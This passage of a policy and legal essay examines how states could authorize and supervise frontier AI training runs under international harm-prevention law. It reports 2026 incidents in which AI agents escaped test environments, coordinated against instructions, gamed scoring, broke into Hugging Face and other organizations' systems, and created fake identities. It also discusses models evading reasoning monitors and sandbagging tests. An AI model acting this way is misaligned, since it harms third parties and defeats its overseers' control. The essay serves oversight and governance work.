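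Internal use can give the model access to more systems, especially if employees let it help train its successor. Each new kind of access could be a major change even if the weights stay the same, much as a new runway changes the risk from an airport that handles the same aircraft. A state could authorize internal use for a stated set of systems and require a new application before the developer gives the model access to others.

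By the time a model is ready for release, the state has the most evidence but the fewest options. It can still keep the model from the public, but the developer has probably already used it.

### One activity or several?

A developer can make dozens of models from one pretrained model, and the Articles do not define where one activity ends and another begins. When calculating compute, the European Commission treats the original developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a state took the same view, the developer would need new authorization only for major changes. If the state instead treated each post-training run as a separate activity, it would have to screen every run, including routine ones that correct a model's tone or grammar.

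OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident contains evidence for both views. According to the company's technical report, the model that did most of the hacking was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. A regulator who looked only at size would have seen little difference between them. The report also describes an internal model from the same family as Astra as "a distinct model with different post-training", and says that post-training shapes much of a model's behaviour. But when OpenAI shut down the research model after the incident, it also stopped training and using the models derived from it, because they might share the problem.

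A developer needs authorization for dangerous post-training whether it is a major change to a covered activity (article 6(1)(b)) or a new covered activity (article 6(1)(a)), so the classification makes little legal difference. One permit could therefore cover a pretrained model and a described range of later training. The developer would seek authorization again before using much more compute than planned, teaching the model a dangerous new skill, giving it a new kind of tool or removing safeguards.

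That arrangement does not work if another company post-trains the model in another country. The second country never authorized the pretraining, so it cannot treat the post-training as a change to an activity it already supervises. It has to assess the post-training as an activity on its own territory, starting from what the pretrained model can already do.

### Harm before release

In 2026, models at both leading American developers entered outside systems during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its agents had left an isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had reported on 16 July that the intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later found that the agents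 had also accessed accounts on four other services. The research model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a state that waited until release to decide would never have assessed it.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 8 May, during training, an agent tried to get around a block on internet access to finish a spreadsheet task. Agents in other training runs gained internet access later that month, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to one of the company's hacking tests, but the employees on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI found a serious compromise of its own systems on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

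If a permit had required OpenAI to report unauthorized internet access during training, a regulator could have heard about the problem more than a month before the attack. The regulator might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff. But it would have had less reason to keep the tests running, and OpenAI would have had to explain why the tests were safe to resume.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and they were looking for ways to trick the automatic scoring. In their recorded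 reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, so OpenAI remains the main source on those warnings.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations, in one case obtaining several hundred rows from a working database. The earliest incident happened in April. The two organizations Anthropic had contacted had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

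Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were told that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that a target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases and was arranging an independent review by METR.

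The UK's AI Security Institute recorded another 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026).

None of this proves that the original training runs carried a risk of significant transboundary harm in the legal sense. Anthropic did not name the organizations its models had entered, and the known damage was far less serious than the closure of a hospital. But harm can begin before release, and a more capable model with the same access could cause more of it.

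Theft before release is harder to illustrate. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorized group had used Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The report came days after a limited release and concerned access to the model rather than a copy of its weights. It shows that restricting who may use a model can fail, but it is weaker evidence about how easily someone could steal an unfinished one.

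### The EU's questions and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organizations based in the EU.

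The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers doubted whether the Act covered the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

The companies' argument would be strongest for a research prototype that nobody outside could use. It would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI also sells that model. A developer has a duty to assess the risks of a model on the market, and could hardly ignore what the model had done in a test. But OpenAI would reply that it had tested the model without the safeguards that customers encounter.

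The Prevention Articles contain no similar exemption. They cover any activity that meets their conditions, whether its purpose is research or profit. The State of origin, probably the United States in these cases, could not avoid its duties by calling a training run or test an experiment. A research exemption in its own law would not remove those duties either, just as Costa Rica's emergency decree did not remove Costa Rica's duties.

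### The case against deciding early

With so little evidence before a run starts, a state that decides early may stop a harmless model or demand expensive precautions for one. Stopping a model also means losing its possible benefits, such as help with finding new medicines or repairing insecure software. The International Law Commission wanted a balance between the interests of the states concerned, so when those states consult each other, they must consider an activity's social, economic and technical advantages as well as its risks.

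Delay can also be very expensive. If 100,000 rented chips stood idle for six months at two dollars an hour each, they would cost about $870 million, roughly six times the price of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would lose less than this because it would find other work for many of the chips, but it might lose customers to a competitor in a country with no such rule. OpenAI says its new security work after the July incident was very costly and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

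Some of the halted work would have made models safer. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the incidents, which was sensible but kept it from learning more about its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI gave priority to safety research when it moved work into more secure systems, but much of its other research was still waiting in August. A blanket halt by a government could therefore prevent developers from gathering the evidence the government wanted.

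The 2026 incidents also give some support for deciding later. An official reading Anthropic's original training plans would not have learned that a testing partner would leave an internet connection open. The official would have learned much more by inspecting the test environment shortly before Anthropic used it. OpenAI's research model was not unusually large, so officials reviewing its planned compute might have cleared it without finding the problem.

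The objection is strong against a single early decision either to refuse a run or to approve it unconditionally. It is weaker if the state approves most plans quickly, subject to conditions, and looks more closely before the model starts to act in post-training. An official who finds too little evidence to refuse a run can still require secure storage, a test at a checkpoint and prompt incident reports.

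The state can safely postpone a hard decision only if it can still prevent the harm later. It may be able to wait if a general-purpose model will stay on well-protected computers. But if a developer plans to train a model on dangerous virus genomes and publish the weights as soon as training ends, the state has to decide about both the training and the publication before the run begins.

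## How could the three methods be combined?

A state can learn a training run's planned compute early but the model's abilities only late, so most recent proposals use more than one kind of evidence. They differ mainly over what should make a developer or model subject to the rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found broad agreement on developers' duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, but much less on what to govern.

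### Four designs

California's advisers, like Heim and Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds*, wanted compute to serve only as an easily applied first filter. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they compared possible triggers by how early a developer can determine them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify them. Test results come late but measure the danger more directly, so the advisers considered them promising for rules against misuse once people agree on which tests to trust. They also warned against letting each company decide alone whether a law covers it, because an earlier New York law on AI allowed this and many companies did nothing.

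The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with case-by-case designation. According to the Act's *Recital 111*, the European Commission can designate a model under 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Test results and the number of business users are also criteria, but they do not exist before training, so a state deciding about a planned run would have to rely on the data and on the model from which the run starts.

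Under the EU's rules, the burden of proof depends on whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, the provider has to rebut the presumption that the model is among the most capable; otherwise, the European Commission has to justify designating it. After designation, the burden shifts to the provider, which under Article 52 can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

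In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The law could apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research each year, and that spending need not fall when a new method lets a company train the same model with less compute. Such a rule would cover a leading developer's small post-training runs and unreleased prototypes, including the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face.

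A state could also measure the research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its chip-hours and how it used them. They think thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if the company tried to mislead the auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee a company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

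California's advisers were wary of triggers based on the developer. They pointed out that small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did in China, and that a size rule might cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. These objections are stronger against counting employees than against counting AI spending, but a spending trigger would still miss a small laboratory training a model on virus genomes. And because the Prevention Articles apply to activities rather than companies, a state would still have to assess what a big spender planned to do.

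According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan responded to Pachocki's limit on loss by proposing to track three other measures alongside pretraining loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evading monitoring matters because developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Testers who looked only for skill at hacking or virus design would miss both changes.

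Different measures can give conflicting answers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November about a company threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but was uncertain. In a securities filing, it said the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A regulator who relied on tests of the current model would have had no reason to act, while one who relied on forecasts would have started preparing.

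A state therefore needs a rule for cases where the methods disagree. Suppose each of the three methods misses 20 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three must flag the run | 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| One flag is enough | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% |

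A regulator who asks for forecasts only above a compute threshold, and for tests only after a worrying forecast, is applying the first rule and could miss nearly half the dangerous runs. It is safer to treat a run as risky if there is any one sign of danger, and to require good evidence before clearing it.

### A procedure in five steps

A State of origin could build a single procedure from these designs. The thresholds and time limits below are invented.

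| Step | What moves a run to the next step | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A trigger, and a plausible route to serious harm abroad | The developer supplies the facts |
| Written forecast | The forecast does not rule out a significant added danger | The developer shows that the danger is small |
| Authorization | The state approves the run with conditions | The developer shows that it can meet them |
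| Tests at set points | Results stay within the forecast | The developer explains any result above it |
| Review | Conditions continue, change or end | Whoever wants a change gives new evidence |

For screening, a developer would file a short form if its run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, if the training data or tasks were on a published list, or if the developer spent more than a set amount on AI each year. The list would include virus genomes and computer break-ins. Officials would have ten working days to close the file or ask for a forecast. They could also screen a run that met none of these criteria, but would have to give written reasons.

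In the forecast, the developer would predict the model's loss, test scores and dangerous abilities, with a range for each, and describe the planned post-training, safeguards and access. If even a model at the most capable end of each range would add little to what criminals can already do with models they can download, the run would need no further steps in the procedure. If the forecast were too vague to settle this, the run would go on to the next step.

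The state would then decide whether the run carried a risk of significant transboundary harm in the legal sense. If it did, the state would notify other states before authorizing or refusing the run. The conditions of an authorization could cover security for the weights, limits on compute and data, dates for tests, and the test results that would stop the run. Officials would record the reasons for their decisions.

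At each test, the regulator would compare the results with the forecast. If a score was above the forecast range, the run would be suspended until the developer had explained the result and the state had confirmed or changed the authorization. A low score would not be enough to relax the conditions, because failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. A developer that wanted lighter conditions would have to show that the testers had made a serious effort to draw out the ability.

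Reviews would take place every six months and after any serious incident. The developer could use them to ask for lighter conditions, and the state could tighten the conditions if it had new, plausible indications of harm.

### Three invented runs

Suppose a regulator receives plans for a general model, a cyber model and a video model. It doesn't know that the first two are dangerous and the video model is harmless.

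A leading developer plans to train the general model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run's size and the developer's spending both trigger screening. The developer forecasts that the model will solve 60 to 75 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the best model anyone can download. The state authorizes the run with strict security and a test halfway through pretraining. At that test, a briefly post-trained copy already solves 80 per cent of the tasks. The run stops for three weeks while the developer improves its security and files a new forecast, and the state later allows only hosted access.

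The cyber model starts from a model that another company trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published. A small security firm wants to post-train it on break-ins with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sell a tool that finds weaknesses in networks. The run uses less than 10²⁵ FLOP and less than a third of the original compute, so the EU would not treat the firm as the provider of a new model. The run is still covered because break-ins are on the published list of tasks. A small trial suggests that the model's success rate at each step of a 20-step attack will rise from 90 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Its chance of completing the attack would then rise from 12 per cent to between 36 and 67 per cent. The tool could be valuable to defenders, so the state allows the run on an isolated network but forbids the firm to publish the weights.

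A film-software company plans to train the video model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough compute to trigger screening. According to the forecast, the model will produce short clips but will not write code or use tools. Someone could use the clips to deceive people abroad, but comparable models are already available. The state closes the file about a month after the company submitted the form. If the company later wanted to train the model to control robots, it would have to file again.

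| Method | General model | Cyber model | Video model | Missed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Flagged | Missed | Cleared | 1 | 0 |
| Compute above 10²⁵ | Flagged | Missed | Flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast of general ability | Flagged | Missed | Cleared | 1 | 0 |
| Tests of the finished model | Flagged late | Flagged late | Cleared | 0 | 0 |
| Five-step procedure | Authorized with conditions | Authorized with conditions | Cleared after the forecast | 0 | 0, after one brief inquiry |

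A forecast of general ability misses the cyber model because hacking makes up only a small part of a broad score. Good tests of the finished models would classify all three correctly, but only after the cyber model had trained on hacking for weeks.

The procedure does well here partly because the examples suit it. A harder test is the invented year from the discussion of compute thresholds, which had 22 dangerous runs among about a thousand. A threshold of 10²⁵ alone missed 7 of them and raised 85 false alarms. Suppose the list of data and tasks catches 6 of those 7, along with 40 more harmless runs. Together, the threshold and the list would flag 21 dangerous runs and 125 harmless ones. If the forecasts then cleared 112 of the harmless runs and, by mistake, one dangerous run, the procedure would end with 2 missed runs and 13 false alarms.

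That result depends heavily on the list. If the list caught only 2 of the 7 smaller dangerous runs, the procedure would miss 6 dangerous runs in total, almost as many as the 10²⁵ threshold missed alone.

### What the procedure would cost

In the invented year, developers would file 146 forms, and 33 runs would wait for authorization. A developer could file while it was still preparing its data, so its chips need not sit idle during the early steps. Authorization would take longer, especially if other states had to reply. Some developers can evidently bear a delay of several weeks. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic said on 30 November it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the timing, and a start-up with one product might not survive a delay that a rich company could easily bear.

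Developers would also have to disclose trade secrets, such as their data, trial results and training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that AI legislation include such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI's self-improvement. Officials could likewise read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Keeping every company's training plans in one government archive would give spies an obvious target.

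A developer would find it harder to game several measures than one. It could submit a low forecast to avoid authorization, but the tests would later expose the low forecast. It could also do much of the work in unreported runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide substantial parts of their work if the rules count only the final end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. More simply, a developer could describe break-in exercises as software repair. Officials would have to inspect samples of the tasks and might still disagree about how to classify them, because genuine repair practice also teaches a model to find flaws.

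Few governments employ many people with the skills for this work. Larsen and colleagues think auditors checking for manipulation of a loss limit would need to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. An article on the legal site Lawfare discusses giving the job to an industry body under government supervision, an idea under consideration in the US executive branch. The body's rules would bind every frontier developer, and members could appeal to the supervising agency and then to the courts. Critics fear the companies would control it. A State of origin could use such a body's expertise, but would remain responsible for the conclusions under the Prevention Articles.

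### Revising the thresholds

The compute trigger would need regular updates. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests a threshold that rises with the compute used in the largest training run. But as the threshold rose, developers could copy older dangerous models without reaching it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold, guided by broad capability tests. If one model needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain score and a later one reached it with 4 × 10²⁵, the panel could lower the threshold by 60 per cent. The method follows actual progress instead of an assumed yearly rate, but works only if developers report their compute honestly.

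The panel would sometimes have to change the measure as well as the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. The panel might therefore set a separate threshold for post-training. California's advisers want lawmakers to allow for replacing a measure altogether, and the European Commission can already update the criteria in Annex XIII without a new law.

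The panel would also need to know what the procedure was missing. If the regulator tested only the runs it had flagged, its records would include few of the dangerous ones it had missed. It could test a random sample of the models it had cleared, although a small sample can't prove much. If one in ten cleared models were dangerous, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

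### When the methods share a blind spot

Combining methods helps much less if they fail for the same reason. Forecasters often extrapolate from test scores, and a panel might use the same scores to revise the compute threshold. AISI found that longer tasks need larger token budgets, so tests with a fixed budget may miss a model's ability to do them. The forecast for the next model would then be too low, and the panel would leave the threshold too high. A model that recognized tests and deliberately scored low could cause the same errors.

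In the earlier calculation, three independent measures that each missed 20 per cent of dangerous runs would all miss only 0.8 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of dangerous runs have an ability that none of the measures can detect. Each measure still misses 20 per cent overall, which means it misses one in nine of the remaining runs. The share that all three miss becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10 per cent

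Adding a fourth measure with the same blind spot would hardly change this figure.

A state can reduce the problem by using evidence that does not depend on test scores. It can bring a run into the procedure based on the run's size, its data and the developer's spending, even if every test would have missed the danger. Incident reports record what models do in real use, and secure storage makes a model harder to steal, whatever its capabilities.

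According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that the models developers use as monitors can improve along with the models they monitor. This partly answers the worry that stronger models will hide more of their reasoning. But a monitor built from the same pretrained model might miss the same things, so a state could require one from a different family. Even then, a small company could train a dangerous model on a kind of data that nobody had thought to list. The company would not have to file a form, so the regulator would probably not learn of the model until it had done some damage.

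## What happens when another state disagrees with the decision?

The government that hosts a training run is the first to decide whether the run is risky, even though it may benefit from the developer's success and would have further duties if it found a risk. Other states do not have to accept its finding, because the legal test of risk is objective. Costa Rica said that its road posed no risk of significant transboundary harm, but the International Court of Justice examined the project and found that it did.

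In practice, the first finding often stands. The State of origin has most of the evidence, the run may be over before anyone abroad hears of it, and the Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Courts can also be slow and reluctant to settle technical questions. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* describes the case that Hungary and Slovakia brought in 1993 over a system of dams on the Danube. The Court received extensive scientific material and visited the site, but ruled in 1997 that it did not need to decide whose science was better founded. It told the two governments to negotiate, and they were still doing so almost 25 years later.

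### Asking for a second look

Under Article 11 of the Prevention Articles, a state that has received no notification may ask the State of origin for one if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity there may involve a risk of significant harm to it. It must send a documented explanation of those grounds. The International Law Commission wants "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", partly because the request can lead to a suspension of the activity. The request is not an accusation that the State of origin broke the law, since that state may have assessed the activity in good faith and found no such risk.

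The State of origin must then take what the Commission calls a "second look". If it still thinks it has no duty to notify, it must say so within a reasonable time and document its own reasons. If the requesting state is not satisfied with those reasons, it can insist on prompt consultations.

In the consultations, the two states look for measures both can accept. Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the size of the risk, the value of the activity to the State of origin, the cost of prevention and whether the operator could do the work in another way. They must also consider the standards the complaining state applies at home. A government that lets its own companies train similar models without assessment would therefore have a weak case.

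If the requesting state asks for interim measures during the talks, the state of origin must arrange appropriate and feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Stopping a large run is expensive. A cheaper measure might be to let pretraining continue under tighter security, test a checkpoint, and postpone the post-training that teaches the model to use tools.

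If the talks fail, the State of origin may still authorize the run. It must take the other state's interests into account, but the other state cannot veto the run, though it keeps any legal rights it has. The International Law Commission cited the 1957 Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal noted that a neighbour acting in bad faith could paralyse negotiations. Such a neighbour could block any project if the State of origin needed its agreement to proceed.

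Under Article 19, if the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can ask for a fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a chairperson who is a national of neither state. If one state nominates nobody within three months, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single person to serve as the commission. Such a commission can usually hold hearings, question witnesses and visit the site. The two states must consider its report in good faith, but they need not follow it.

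An uncooperative State of origin could thus delay for nine months before the Secretary-General could appoint anyone, and many training runs would be finished by then. A more basic weakness is that the Articles are not a treaty. Courts have treated their main duties as customary law, but it would be hard to argue that custom includes a three-member commission with a fixed timetable. A State of origin could probably decline to take part unless it had agreed to the procedure elsewhere.

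### Romania's complaint about a canal

Parties to the Espoo Convention have agreed to something similar. UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the amended text of that treaty, lets a country that has not been notified of a listed project ask for information if it thinks the project will harm it. If the two governments then disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can send the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent.

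Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president who is a national of neither country. If a government refuses to appoint anyone, UNECE's executive secretary eventually makes the appointment. Both governments must supply all relevant documents, and the experts must protect anything they receive in confidence. The inquiry can go on even if one side stays away. The commission's opinion is due within two months, or four if the experts need more time, and is only advisory. The *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* uses inquiry commissions to consider whether an activity counts as hazardous, which is even closer to the question about training runs.

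Romania used the Espoo procedure against Ukraine over the Bystroe Canal, a shipping route through the Danube Delta. Ukraine had told Romania about the project in 2002 but did not supply the information the treaty required, and it completed its impact assessment only after work had begun. In July 2006 the three experts concluded unanimously that the first phase was likely to cause significant harm across the border and that the second would cause more. *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (Shepherd, 2006) reported that the experts expected dredging to destroy floodplain where fish spawn and birds nest, and sediment to harm fish downstream.

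In 2008 the treaty's members declared Ukraine in breach and issued a formal caution, but Ukraine began full-scale work on the second phase of the project in 2010. By 2021 it had reformed its assessment law, drafted a plan to make up for the damage and notified Romania of a new version of the project. According to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, the caution was still in force then because Ukraine had not met all its obligations.

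The inquiry settled the scientific question that the Court had avoided in the Hungarian case, and it gave other governments firm grounds for criticizing Ukraine. But it came about two years after Ukraine had finished the first phase of the canal. The treaty's two-month limit also proved tight, and a working group of its members later recorded in UNECE (2007) that the time limits might be applied flexibly. Flexible limits may suit a canal, which takes years to build, but an inquiry into a training run would have to start from documents the developer had prepared in advance to finish in time to be useful.

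### What could a suspicious state prove?

Suppose that government A hears that a company in country B is about to start a very large training run. B has notified nobody. A has no access to the company, but it does have some information about the run.

| Evidence | What A could find out | What A would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The data centre has about 100,000 H100-class chips, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days | Whether the chips are doing one run, many small ones or work for customers |
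| Loss | Published figures for the company's earlier models | The forecast for the new model |
| Test results | Scores for the company's last model, including A's own tests of the public version | What the new model will be able to do |
| Past conduct | Reports of incidents, such as agents entering outside systems | Whether the company has fixed the causes |

State A might not know which government to ask. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. State A could therefore know roughly how much hardware the company has without knowing where it will train the model, and the location normally determines the State of origin.

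The size of the data centre would not be reasonable grounds by itself, since B could answer that the chips were serving customers. A's case would be much stronger if the company had announced a more capable successor to a model that had already taken over a hardened test network, and if its agents had broken into another company's systems during earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's results and the Hugging Face incident would be evidence of this kind. B could reply that nobody was defending the test network, that the public version has safeguards and that the company has since improved its security. Those would be good points to include in B's documented answer, but A needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the run *may* involve a risk. Evidence like this looks like more than vague apprehension, though B could dispute whether it is enough, since the International Law Commission gives no example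 of sufficient grounds.

Article 11 would be of little use against a small laboratory training a model on virus genomes. Satellites would not find the laboratory, and it might have no earlier models to test, so state A would have nothing to document.

### Secrets

B may also withhold the evidence that would settle the matter. Article 14 lets a State of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. The International Law Commission calls this a narrow exception. B must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the kind and extent of harm that A might suffer.

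For AI, the exception covers much of what A would want to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Both concerns are reasonable, since a training plan would help competitors and a list of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals.

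B could still tell A that the run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, that B expects the model to be better than its predecessor at breaking into networks, and that B has scheduled a test halfway through the run. It could also tell A which kinds of hospital equipment to repair first. None of this would reveal how the company trains its models.

A can't tell what a summary leaves out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August on how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version put the effect at less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the confidential version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public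 statement was consistent with the estimate but gave readers a different impression of how close the company was to a factor of two. A government summarizing a risk assessment for a foreign rival would have at least as much reason to choose its words carefully.

### Assessors inside the companies

One answer is to let someone both sides trust read the original. The leading American developers began to do something like this in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave a team of six from METR access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's published conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

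OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

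These assessors can see things that a foreign government cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Assessors can also make redactions less worrying. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work. A foreign government would still not see the redacted passages, but it would learn whether an outside reader thought they mattered.

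Critics have questioned both the independence of outside assessors and the access they receive. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

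Another problem for A is that the companies chose these assessors, and nobody appointed them to protect foreigners. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce cover how models behave rather than what criminals could do with them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, so the range of risks assessed may widen. B could make the arrangement much more useful by writing it into the permit, so that the company could not end it, and by letting A put questions to the assessors.

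### Institutes, standards and an international body

A government testing institute has more authority than a non-profit, but B's own institute would work for the government whose finding A disputes. An institute in a third country avoids that problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested OpenAI's models on its Zero Energy network. It ran those tests on a version of the models without safeguards, and a third-country institute would need the developer's cooperation to do the same.

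A and B might also get different results from the same model if, for example, one set a lower token limit than the other. One institute could then accurately report that the model was dangerous, and the other, just as accurately, that it usually failed. The Espoo countries foresaw a similar problem with pollution. An appendix to the UNECE text suggests that neighbours calibrate their monitoring devices against each other, harmonize their methods and agree on threshold levels. For AI, the institutes could agree on tools, token limits and the number of attempts, then run the same test on the same model to check that their results match. They would have to keep some tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train on them.

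Agreements between pairs of states would become unmanageable, because a dangerous model may concern nearly every country and one state cannot consult each of them separately. The International Law Commission suggests that states may exchange information through an international organization when it concerns many of them.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government institutes. The institutes would begin with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor whether countries kept to them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not buy the most advanced chips. This would give countries that import chips a strong reason to join, but it would matter much less to countries that design or make them. Belfield thinks the whole project may take decades.

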